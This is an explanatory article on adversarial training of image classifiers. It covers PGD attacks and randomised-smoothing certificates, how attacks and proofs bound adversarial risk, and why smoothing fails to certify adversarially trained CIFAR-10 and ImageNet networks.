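# Are adversarially trained networks robust if randomised smoothing cannot certify them? What PGD attacks show

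## What are adversarial training, PGD attacks and robustness certificates?

Adversarial training teaches neural networks, mostly image classifiers, to keep giving the right answer when someone makes a small change to the input that is meant to cause an error. To check whether it worked, researchers can attack the network, usually with an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD), and count the images on which the attack succeeds. They can also try to produce a certificate, which is a proof that no change within stated limits would alter the network's answer. Adversarially trained networks withstand many attacks, but randomised smoothing, the certification method that scales best to large networks, usually proves little or nothing about them.

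### Adversarial examples

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For every number in the image, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it by 0.007 in the direction that did. On the scale GoogLeNet uses, that is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The altered picture still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

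Random changes of the same size do far less harm, as we can see in a classifier that multiplies each of an image's n numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up and shift the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Random noise raises the score through some pixels and lowers it through others, so the effects cancel on average. The damage from a well-chosen change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the change to each pixel is too small to see. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, despite their nonlinear parts, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because it only rewards correct answers on the training images.

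### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and may add any perturbation δ to the image x as long as the size of δ is within a budget ε.

The size of δ can be measured with different norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget limits this total, so the attacker can make small changes across the image or a larger change in one place.

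Most papers use the same few budgets, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted from earlier work for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1, so 8/255 means eight steps on the original scale. (Some papers skip the rescaling and write ε = 8.) *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones, and all 186 still fell under these budgets, 98 of them under CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ 8/255.

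The ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 allows larger total changes than the ℓ2 budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing all of them by the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so Bunzel treats the ℓ2 budget as the weaker threat. However, the ℓ2 budget also allows some changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids, such as moving a single colour value by half its range. Robustness under one norm therefore does not determine robustness under the other.

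The budgets have to be small so that the right answer stays the same throughout the allowed set. If the perturbation really turned a cat into a dog, a network that changed its answer would be correct. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give the extreme case of an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range and can therefore turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could identify. Small budgets also exclude many changes that preserve the right answer, such as a slight rotation, which can change many pixel values by much more than 8/255. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the everyday sense.

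### Adversarial risk and robust accuracy

With a threat model in hand, robustness becomes a number. Write f(x) for the class that the network predicts for the image x, and y for the correct class. Adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn image has at least one point in its allowed set where the network is wrong:

R(f) = E [ max { 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y] : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } ]

The term 1[…] is the 0-1 loss, which is one for a wrong prediction and zero for a right one. The maximum takes the worst allowed δ for each image separately, and E averages the resulting loss over images and their labels. Robust accuracy is 1 − R(f). On a test set, it is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

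The maximum makes adversarial risk a severe measure. A network that errs on even one point in a billion around an image counts as wrong on that image. Adversarial risk can never be lower than the ordinary error rate, because δ = 0 is always allowed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines it for any loss function and treats it as a proxy for the worst loss over every possible input. Finding that worst loss would require a search of the whole input space, while adversarial risk requires a search only near each known image, where one can assume that the label does not change.

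Even the local search is too large to carry out exhaustively. If the attacker sticks to whole steps on the 0 to 255 scale, a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 choices for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so the number of possible pictures around a single image has about 3,780 digits. There are cleverer methods than enumeration, but Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. The true adversarial risk of a large network is therefore well defined, but in general nobody can compute it.

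### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training tries to make that number small anyway. Mądry and colleagues put it in the form that has become standard, as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of E [ max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Cross-entropy replaces the 0-1 loss because the 0-1 loss jumps between two values and has no slope for training to follow. The inner problem is to find the most damaging perturbation of each image, and the outer problem is to find weights for which even that perturbation does little damage. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that the order matters because, with the maximum on the inside, the attacker moves second and can tailor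 each perturbation to the weights the defender has already chosen.

No outside attacker takes part in the training. The training program plays both sides, in a loop:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image, using the network as it currently stands, to find a perturbation with high loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, and adjust the weights to lower it.

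PGD usually performs the second step, the inner maximisation, by increasing the loss step by step while staying within the budget. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started each attack at a random point near the image and took seven steps of size 2/255 within a total budget of 8/255. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so this training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

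Seven steps uphill find the true maximum only by luck. The loss, as a function of the image, has many separate peaks, and a method that follows the slope ends up on one of those within reach. Integer programming can find the exact maximum for small networks, but running it for every image on every pass through the training data would be impractical. The approximation also weakens the justification for the third step of the loop, which relies on Danskin's theorem. The theorem implies that the gradient of a maximum equals the ordinary gradient taken at the maximising point. It assumes that this point has actually been found, and that the function is smoother than those computed by networks with the usual building blocks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, but respond that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during their training runs.

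How well the program solves the inner problem strongly affects what the network learns. Early adversarial training used a single step, the same one that made a network label the panda a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the error rate on single-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, so the deliberate choice of direction mattered. But Mądry and colleagues later attacked single-step-trained networks with PGD and found that they had no robustness at large budgets. The networks had learned to handle little beyond the narrow range of examples that the single-step attack produces.

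Training against PGD fixes that failure, and this report concerns the networks it produces. The same worry remains in a milder form, however. If the true inner maximum were small for an image, the loss would be guaranteed to be small at every allowed perturbation. But training lowers the loss that PGD finds, which may be below the true maximum.

### Attacking a network and certifying it

Nobody can compute the true risk of a large network, so researchers bound it from above and below. An attack searches for a perturbation that makes the network err. One success proves that the network is not robust on that image, so the share of images on which every attack fails is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification tries to prove that the prediction stays the same throughout the allowed region, and the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound. Some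 certification methods analyse the network's own computations. Randomised smoothing instead builds a new classifier that takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image. Its proofs apply to that new classifier and hold with a stated high probability. Adversarial training is an empirical defence, because the evidence for it is that attacks have failed. A certified defence includes a method of proof, and its designers often train the network to make the proof succeed.

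Suppose researchers test a network on 1,000 images. PGD produces a wrong answer on 400 of them, including those the network gets wrong without any perturbation. A verifier, which is a program that searches for proofs of robustness, certifies 250 of the others. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 25%, the lower bound from the verifier, and 60%, the upper bound from PGD. The gap between the bounds comes from the remaining 350 images, which have neither a known adversarial example nor a proof that none exists.

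We can conclude little about those 350 images from either kind of failure. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example to find, or the search may have missed one. Uesato and colleagues define a network's "obscurity" to an attack as the amount by which the attack underestimates the true risk. A network with high obscurity looks robust only because the attack is bad at finding its errors. When a proof fails, the image may have an adversarial example nearby, or the method may be too crude to rule one out. Many verifiers replace the exact set of the network's possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set includes a wrong answer, the verifier cannot certify the image, even if the exact set contains none.

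Croce and colleagues trust the upper bound on robustness from attacks more than the lower bound from certificates. They leave certificates out of their leaderboard, arguing that the upper bounds are typically much tighter and that certified lower bounds often fall far below the true robustness, especially when a network was not trained for certification. Adversarially trained networks were not, which is a reason to think that many of them lack certificates because the method of proof is weak. This cannot be shown for any particular network from that argument alone, and attacks can also miss adversarial examples that exist.

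## Why does a PGD attack give only a lower bound on adversarial risk?

Adversarial risk depends on the worst point in the allowed set around each image, but PGD tries only a few dozen or a few thousand of those points. Every error it finds is real, but it can miss others, so the risk it measures can't exceed the true risk but may be lower. The size of the gap depends on how well the search works.

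### How PGD searches

PGD climbs the network's loss in small steps and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. (The name says "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) For an ℓ∞ budget ε, the update is

x_{t+1} = clip( Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(θ, x_t, y)) ) )

Here x_t is the perturbed image after t steps, α is the step size, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Π and clip are the two corrections in steps 3 and 4 below. A full attack on an image x with correct label y runs as follows:

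1. **Random start.** Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. **Signed gradient step.** Compute the gradient, then move every value by α in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the gradient's sign matters, so a pixel with a weak effect moves as far as one with a strong effect.
3. **Projection.** If a value is now more than ε away from its original, set it to the nearest value that is within ε.
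4. **Clipping.** Set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so that the result is still a valid picture.
5. **Repetition.** Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the network's answer is wrong.
6. **Restarts.** Run the whole attack again from new random starts, and count the image as a failure if any run succeeded.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

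*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using a typical recent setting of 20 steps of size 0.25ε with three restarts. The steps add up to 5ε, more than enough to cross the 2ε range allowed for each pixel value. The seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used during CIFAR-10 training were also 0.25ε each, so they add up to 1.75ε, which is not quite enough to cross the range.

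### Three steps by hand

Take a picture with only three pixel values, x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.05), and a linear classifier that computes the score

s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.35

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The picture shows a cat and its score is 0.40, so the classifier is right. The attacker has a budget of ε = 0.10 and takes steps of α = 0.08.

The loss rises as the score falls, so the attack should move each pixel against the sign of its weight. That means lowering the first and third pixels and raising the second. Suppose the random start adds (0.06, 0.02, −0.03).

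| | After the signed step | After projection | After clipping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0.56, 0.42, 0.02) | 0.51 |
| Step 1 | (0.48, 0.50, −0.06) | (0.48, 0.50, −0.05) | (0.48, 0.50, 0.00) | 0.09 |
| Step 2 | (0.40, 0.58, −0.08) | (0.40, 0.50, −0.05) | (0.40, 0.50, 0.00) | −0.15 |
| Step 3 | (0.32, 0.58, −0.08) | (0.40, 0.50, −0.05) | (0.40, 0.50, 0.00) | −0.15 |

The random start raised the score, but after two steps the classifier predicts "dog". The third step changes nothing because projection and clipping undo it.

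In this case PGD has found the worst allowed point. The score is linear, so it is lowest when each pixel value is at whichever end of its range lowers the score, and the search stopped there. If the constant in the score were −0.15 instead of −0.35, the attack would stop at the same point with a score of 0.05. The attack would then have failed, which would prove that no allowed change makes the classifier label this cat a dog.

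That reasoning doesn't hold for a neural network, whose gradient can point in different directions at different places. For example, a network's loss might depend on a single pixel value, which the attack can vary between 0.40 and 0.60. The loss has a low peak at 0.40, a valley at 0.57 and a high peak at 0.60, and the network errs only near the high peak. If the steps are small, PGD reaches the error only when it starts to the right of the valley, in 15% of the range. One run from a random starting point therefore misses the error 85% of the time. Ten runs all miss it about 20% of the time, and twenty runs about 4%.

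This is why evaluators use restarts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that at least random starts numbering ten work well. It also recommends keeping the worst result for the network on each image, instead of the single most successful run. If two runs each fool the network on 300 images, and 280 of these are the same, the network has failed on 320 images in total. To check that the attack has taken enough steps, an evaluator can double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, Carlini and colleagues expect the search to settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite a case in which researchers needed a million.

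### Bounding the risk from both sides

An attack and a certificate together confine the true risk to an interval. To prove this, fix a network f, an image x with correct label y, and a budget ε, and define three quantities that are each either 0 or 1:

- a = 1 if the attack found an allowed δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y.
- r = 1 if any such δ exists.
- c = 1 if f(x) = y and a certificate proves that the prediction is constant over all allowed δ.

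An image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation has a = 1, because δ = 0 is allowed. The condition f(x) = y in the last line is necessary because a network's prediction can be provably constant within ε of x and still be wrong. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define local robustness as f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within ε of x, which does not depend on the correct label. They call a certification method sound if it reports robustness only where this property holds.

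For every image, a ≤ r ≤ 1 − c. Consider the left-hand inequality first. If a = 1, the attack has produced a δ of the required kind, so one exists and r = 1. If a = 0, the inequality holds because r cannot be negative. For the right-hand inequality, suppose c = 1. Soundness then gives f(x + δ) = f(x) = y for every allowed δ, so no adversarial example exists and r = 0. If c = 0, the right-hand side is 1, which r cannot exceed. Averaging over images gives

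risk found by the attack ≤ true adversarial risk ≤ 1 − certified accuracy

The same argument works for distances. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the robust radius of an image for a given classifier and describes certification as proving a lower bound on it. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the radius cannot be larger than the distance to an adversarial example the attack has found.

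The proof uses the same f and the same allowed set throughout. If the certificate covers a different classifier, such as the majority vote in randomised smoothing, then c does not bound r for the original network, and the right-hand inequality can fail. It can also fail if the certificate covers too small a region. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees ℓ∞ robustness only up to about 2.3/255, because changing all 3,072 values by that much moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. An attack with a budget of 8/255 could therefore succeed on a certified image without contradicting the certificate. Clipping does not invalidate the inequality, because it only shrinks the set of points available to the attacker, and a certificate for the larger set also covers the smaller one. If the certificates hold only with high probability, so does the upper bound on risk.

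A complete certification method, which either proves robustness or produces an adversarial example, would shrink the interval to a point. Mangal and colleagues note that existing complete methods have trouble scaling to modern networks, so for large networks we can usually only narrow the risk to an interval.

### A numerical example

Suppose an evaluator tests a network on 1,000 images. The network misclassifies 130 of them with no perturbation. PGD makes it misclassify another 350, and a verifier proves that it is correct and robust on 200 of the rest.

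| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any perturbation | 130 |
| Right at first, but PGD finds an error | 350 |
| Right, no error found and no proof | 320 |
| Right and provably robust | 200 |

The attack proves that the risk is at least (130 + 350)/1,000 = 0.48, and the verifier proves that it is at most 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The other 320 images are undecided.

Papers report these results with different denominators, which makes them easy to misread. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes the two usual measures. Robust accuracy under attack is measured over all test images, so here it is 52%. The attack success rate is measured over only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so it is 350 out of 870, or about 40%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives 60%, which overstates robust accuracy by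 eight percentage points.

The interval from 0.48 to 0.80 applies only to these 1,000 images. As Carlini and colleagues point out, proving robustness for one set of images does not prove it for any other image. Adversarial risk is a probability over all the images that the network might be given, so we also need to allow for sampling error.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple allowance. If n independent quantities each lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability to 5% with n = 1,000 gives

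t = √( ln 20 / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.039

The inequality applies to the true values of r, even though we do not know them all. Their average on the test set is at least 0.48, because r = 1 for every input on which the attack succeeds. With 95% confidence, the population risk is therefore at least 0.48 − 0.039, or about 0.44. The same calculation in the other direction puts it below about 0.84, also with 95% confidence.

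This lower bound holds even if the evaluator tried many attacks on these images and kept whichever worked best, because any successful attack proves that the network fails on that image, however the evaluator found it. But the images must be independent draws from the population of interest, and the network's designers must not have trained it on them or picked it from many candidates because it did well on them.

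With 10,000 images, the allowance for sampling error would shrink to about 0.012. The share of undecided images would stay near 32%, because testing more images does not improve the attack or the verifier.

### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues use the term "surrogate" adversarial risk for the average loss at the points the attack returns. A network's obscurity to an attack is the true adversarial risk minus this surrogate risk.

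Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate, meaning it is right on average over possible test sets, whereas the surrogate risk is "biased downwards". A larger test set brings the surrogate risk closer to its expected value, which is below the true risk by the amount of obscurity. In the numerical example, the network's obscurity to PGD on the test images is between 0 and 0.32.

Obscurity depends on both the network and the attack, so a stronger attack can lower it without any change to the network. The additional errors that the stronger attack finds give a lower bound on the network's obscurity to the weaker one. Uesato and colleagues used a stronger attack to cut the accuracy of one defence, which cleans up images before classifying them, from 75% to 10%, so its obscurity to the original attack was at least 65 percentage points. They call a network "transparent" if it has low obscurity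 to some efficient attack.

Adversarial training can lower the surrogate risk by making the network more robust or by making its errors harder for the attack to find. The training loss does not distinguish between the two.

### What a failed attack is worth

If PGD produces errors on 48% of a set of images, that proves the network is not robust on those images. Anyone can check the result by confirming that each perturbation is within the allowed size and that the network misclassifies the altered image. The quality of the attack doesn't matter, because a perturbation found by luck would count too.

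A PGD attack can always underestimate adversarial risk. Mangal and colleagues note that robust accuracy measured by attack depends on the date of the evaluation, because it reflects the best attack available at the time. For a fixed network and fixed images, adding the results of a new attack can lower robust accuracy but cannot raise it. Still, a single new adversarial example changes the estimate very little. Jung and Szyller contrast this with a certificate, which is refuted by one counterexample within the certified region. A reported robust accuracy of 52% already allows for errors on 48% of images, so overturning it takes many new failures.

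How much we learn from a failed attack depends on how likely it was to find an adversarial example if one existed. Suppose that half of the images a network classifies correctly have adversarial examples nearby. If PGD finds 95% of those that exist, an image on which it fails has only about a 5% chance of being vulnerable. If PGD finds just 20% of them, the chance is still 44%, slightly below the 50% before the attack. In both cases the evaluator sees only that the network still classifies the image correctly at the end of the attack.

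Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether an evaluation would detect adversarial examples if the network had any. They think this is easier to reason about in advance than robustness. For instance, if a network contains an operation with no useful gradient, we can predict before running any attacks that PGD will have difficulty finding adversarial examples.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack by planting adversarial examples and checking whether it finds them. They keep every layer of the defended network except the last. They draw random points around a test image, some well inside the allowed region and others on its boundary, and train a new last layer to put the two groups into different classes. If it separates them perfectly, every boundary point is an adversarial example for the new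 network. They then run the attack that the defence's designers used to evaluate it. They also try about the same number of random points, because a test that random guessing can pass would reveal little about the attack.

The original evaluation failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11 with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. A failure means that the evaluation gives no reason to believe the defence works, although the defence may still be useful. Even an evaluation that passes is not conclusive, because the planted examples depend on a new last layer and the original network may have adversarial examples that are harder to find.

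### The argument that PGD is nearly optimal

Mądry and colleagues had an empirical reason to think that PGD misses little. They took five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss levelled off. The runs reached many distinct peaks in the loss, about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. Yet for any given image and network, the loss was very similar at all the peaks, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the peaks were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

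Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss, would find much higher peaks than PGD does. If they are right, a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks. They considered this a broad guarantee in practice because machine learning relies almost entirely on first-order methods. They compared it to modern cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing time but doesn't guarantee protection against those with unlimited time.

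The experiment does not rule out a much higher peak that the runs never reached, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. If 100,000 random starts all miss such a peak, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.003% of starting points lead to it. Even a wide region can occupy a smaller share than that, because volumes shrink quickly in high dimensions. A region half as wide as the allowed set in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions fills only about one part in 10^925 of it. PGD is more likely to find such a region than its volume suggests, because it can climb in from outside, but only if the slope leads there.

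Similar losses can also hide different answers. When the loss is close to the level at which the network's answer changes, a slightly higher peak may be enough to produce an error. Mądry and colleagues' own results on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, show how much this can matter:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
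| 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

The measured risk rises from 6.8% under the weakest of these attacks to 10.7% under the strongest. An evaluator who stopped at 40 steps and one start would have missed over a third of the failures that the strongest PGD attack found.

Even the point with the highest loss may not be misclassified, because cross-entropy loss is only a proxy for misclassification. Suppose that at one point a network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.20 and every other class about 0.09. The loss is 1.61, but the answer is right. At another point, it gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. Maximising cross-entropy favours the first point. Uesato and colleagues avoid this problem by having PGD minimise the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, which is negative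 exactly when the network errs.

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) proves that the PGD attack used in training converges for two-layer networks if the loss it maximises is changed to a lower bound on the 0-1 loss. This guarantee does not extend to the deep networks and standard losses that most robustness evaluations use.

For deep networks, the evidence comes from trying other kinds of attack. Uesato and colleagues worried that adversarial training might make a network's errors hard to find with gradients, so they also used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients. SPSA estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its values at pairs of points a short distance apart, so it can detect a trend that PGD would miss because of small ripples in the loss. With a budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under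 PGD and 51% under SPSA. Only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD.

Uesato and colleagues call this result "far from conclusive", but it counts against the worry they set out to test. If misleading gradients had kept PGD from finding many errors, an attack that does not use gradients should have found more of them. The result is weaker evidence against isolated peaks, because SPSA also moves uphill in small steps from a nearby starting point and could miss the same peaks as PGD.

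## Why does randomised smoothing fail to certify adversarially trained networks?

Randomised smoothing works only if a network can recognise images under heavy random noise. On CIFAR-10, a common noise level moves an image about eight times as far as the largest perturbation used in adversarial training at ℓ∞ 8/255, and adversarially trained networks misclassify most of the noisy images. These errors are little evidence about the small perturbations that adversarial training is meant to resist. Even where smoothing succeeds, its proof applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the network PGD attacks, and it rarely covers all perturbations within the usual ℓ∞ limit.

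### The smoothing theorem

Let f be the original network, called the base classifier, and g the smoothed classifier built from its majority vote. With Gaussian noise η, the vote on an image x is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Randomised smoothing adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, using the same σ for every image. With colour values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.25 typically changes each value by about 64 of the 255 steps, while attacks are usually limited to changes of eight steps.

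The standard guarantee comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let pA be the probability of f's most common answer on noisy copies of x, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer at x + δ for every δ whose ℓ2 length is less than

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a normally distributed quantity has a 97.7% chance of falling below its mean plus two standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If we assume the worst case for the runner-up, pB = 1 − pA, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires a pA of about 0.977.

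| Share of noisy copies with the top answer (pA) | R at σ = 0.25 | R at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.977 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 |

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose all we know about f is that it answers "cat" on a share pA of the noisy copies of x. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, all the noisy copies shift by δ too. The share of shifted copies that f labels "cat" depends on where f makes its errors, so we look for the worst possible arrangement of errors.

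1. The worst f answers "cat" at the points that are most typical of the old cloud compared with the new one. This leaves as few cats as possible in the new cloud.
2. How typical a point is of one cloud compared with the other depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with cats on the near side and dogs on the far side.
3. For the cat side to contain a share pA of the old cloud, the boundary must be at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x.
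4. Cats keep their majority in the new cloud as long as its centre has not reached the boundary, which means as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

R is the largest radius that can be certified from pA and pB alone. For any perturbation δ longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has the same two probabilities but for which the smoothed classifier g changes its answer. If f is linear, g is identical to f and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For other networks, g may be robust to perturbations much larger than R.

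The theorem holds for any classifier f, so smoothing works with networks of any size or design. For the same reason, the certificate must hold for the worst classifier with the observed probabilities, even if that classifier is nothing like the actual network.

### Estimating the radius

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer as the candidate.
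2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears. (Reusing the first 100 would bias the estimate upwards.)
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence, and set pB to one minus this bound.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

If σ = 0.25 and the candidate appears 98,000 times, the lower bound on pA is about 0.9786 and the radius is about 0.507. If 0.98 were the exact probability, the radius would be 0.513, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by only about 1%.

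Estimating pA from a finite sample reduces the certified radius more when f is nearly always right. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the lower bound on pA is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can get a certified radius larger than about 0.95, even if f gives the same answer for every possible input.

### Robust networks without certificates

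In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have about the same length, σ√d, where d is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the length is 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The noisy copies therefore form a thin shell around the image, and practically none are close to it.

A network could give the right answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of 1 from an image, and the same wrong answer everywhere else. It would be robust at that image, even at twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But the chance that a noisy copy of the image falls within that distance is less than one in 10^2,800, so the network would misclassify all 100,000 noisy copies. The smoothed classifier would then misclassify the image, and the procedure would certify the wrong answer with a radius of 0.95, so the image would add nothing to certified accuracy.

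For smoothing to certify the right answer at a radius of 0.5, the network would have to be right throughout a ball of radius about 14.2, which is 28 times the certified radius.

Smoothing can also give a certificate when the base network is not robust. Suppose another network f is wrong everywhere within a distance of 1 from the image and right everywhere else. It classifies all the noisy copies correctly, so smoothing certifies a radius of 0.95. The certificate is valid for the smoothed classifier g, but f misclassifies every point in the certified region, including the image itself.

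Real networks do not have boundaries like these, but the examples prove that without some assumption about f, we cannot infer that f is fragile from a missing certificate or that f is robust from a certificate for g.

### What noise does to adversarially trained networks

Cohen and colleagues expected smoothing to work only if the network had been trained on noisy images. A network trained only on ordinary images may not learn to classify noisy ones, because they look so different. Adversarial training doesn't teach it to do so either, because it changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, which leaves an image far closer to the original than its noisy copies are.

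In *Adversarially Robust Classifier with Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021) measured the effect by testing several networks on noisy images before and after adjusting their batch normalisation. Batch-normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network, using means and variances saved from training. Noise changes the typical size of these values, so the saved statistics no longer fit. Nandy and colleagues re-estimated the statistics from noisy test images and left the weights unchanged. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

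| Training | No noise | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.25, re-estimated | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.5, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 10.9 | 40.1 | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 82.1 | 40.2 | 74.2 | 16.1 | 62.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 1.0 | 81.6 | 47.5 | 75.8 | 21.5 | 64.9 |
| On noise with σ = 0.5 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 73.0 | 61.2 | 66.8 |

With its original statistics, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy falls from 82.1% to 40.2% at the lower noise level and to 16.1% at the higher one. It kept 51.9% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. Even if all its correct answers under the lower noise came from images on which PGD failed, it would classify only 77% of the noisy copies of those images correctly. So on many images, PGD finds no error within the budget, but random noise at a much greater distance often causes one.

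A linear classifier would not behave like this. If its weights are all the same size and it resists every ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on some image, its boundary must be at least 1.74 away in ℓ2 distance. Noise can cause an error only through its component at right angles to the boundary. That component has a standard deviation of 0.25, so it would have to reach about seven standard deviations or more to cause an error. The noise results suggest that the real network's boundaries far from an image are very different from a flat boundary, which makes noise a poor guide to how the network behaves close to the image.

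The drop was even larger on ImageNet. The accuracy of a network adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 fell from 62.8% to 3.9% at σ = 0.25, below an ordinary network's 11.8%, and to 0.4% at σ = 0.5.

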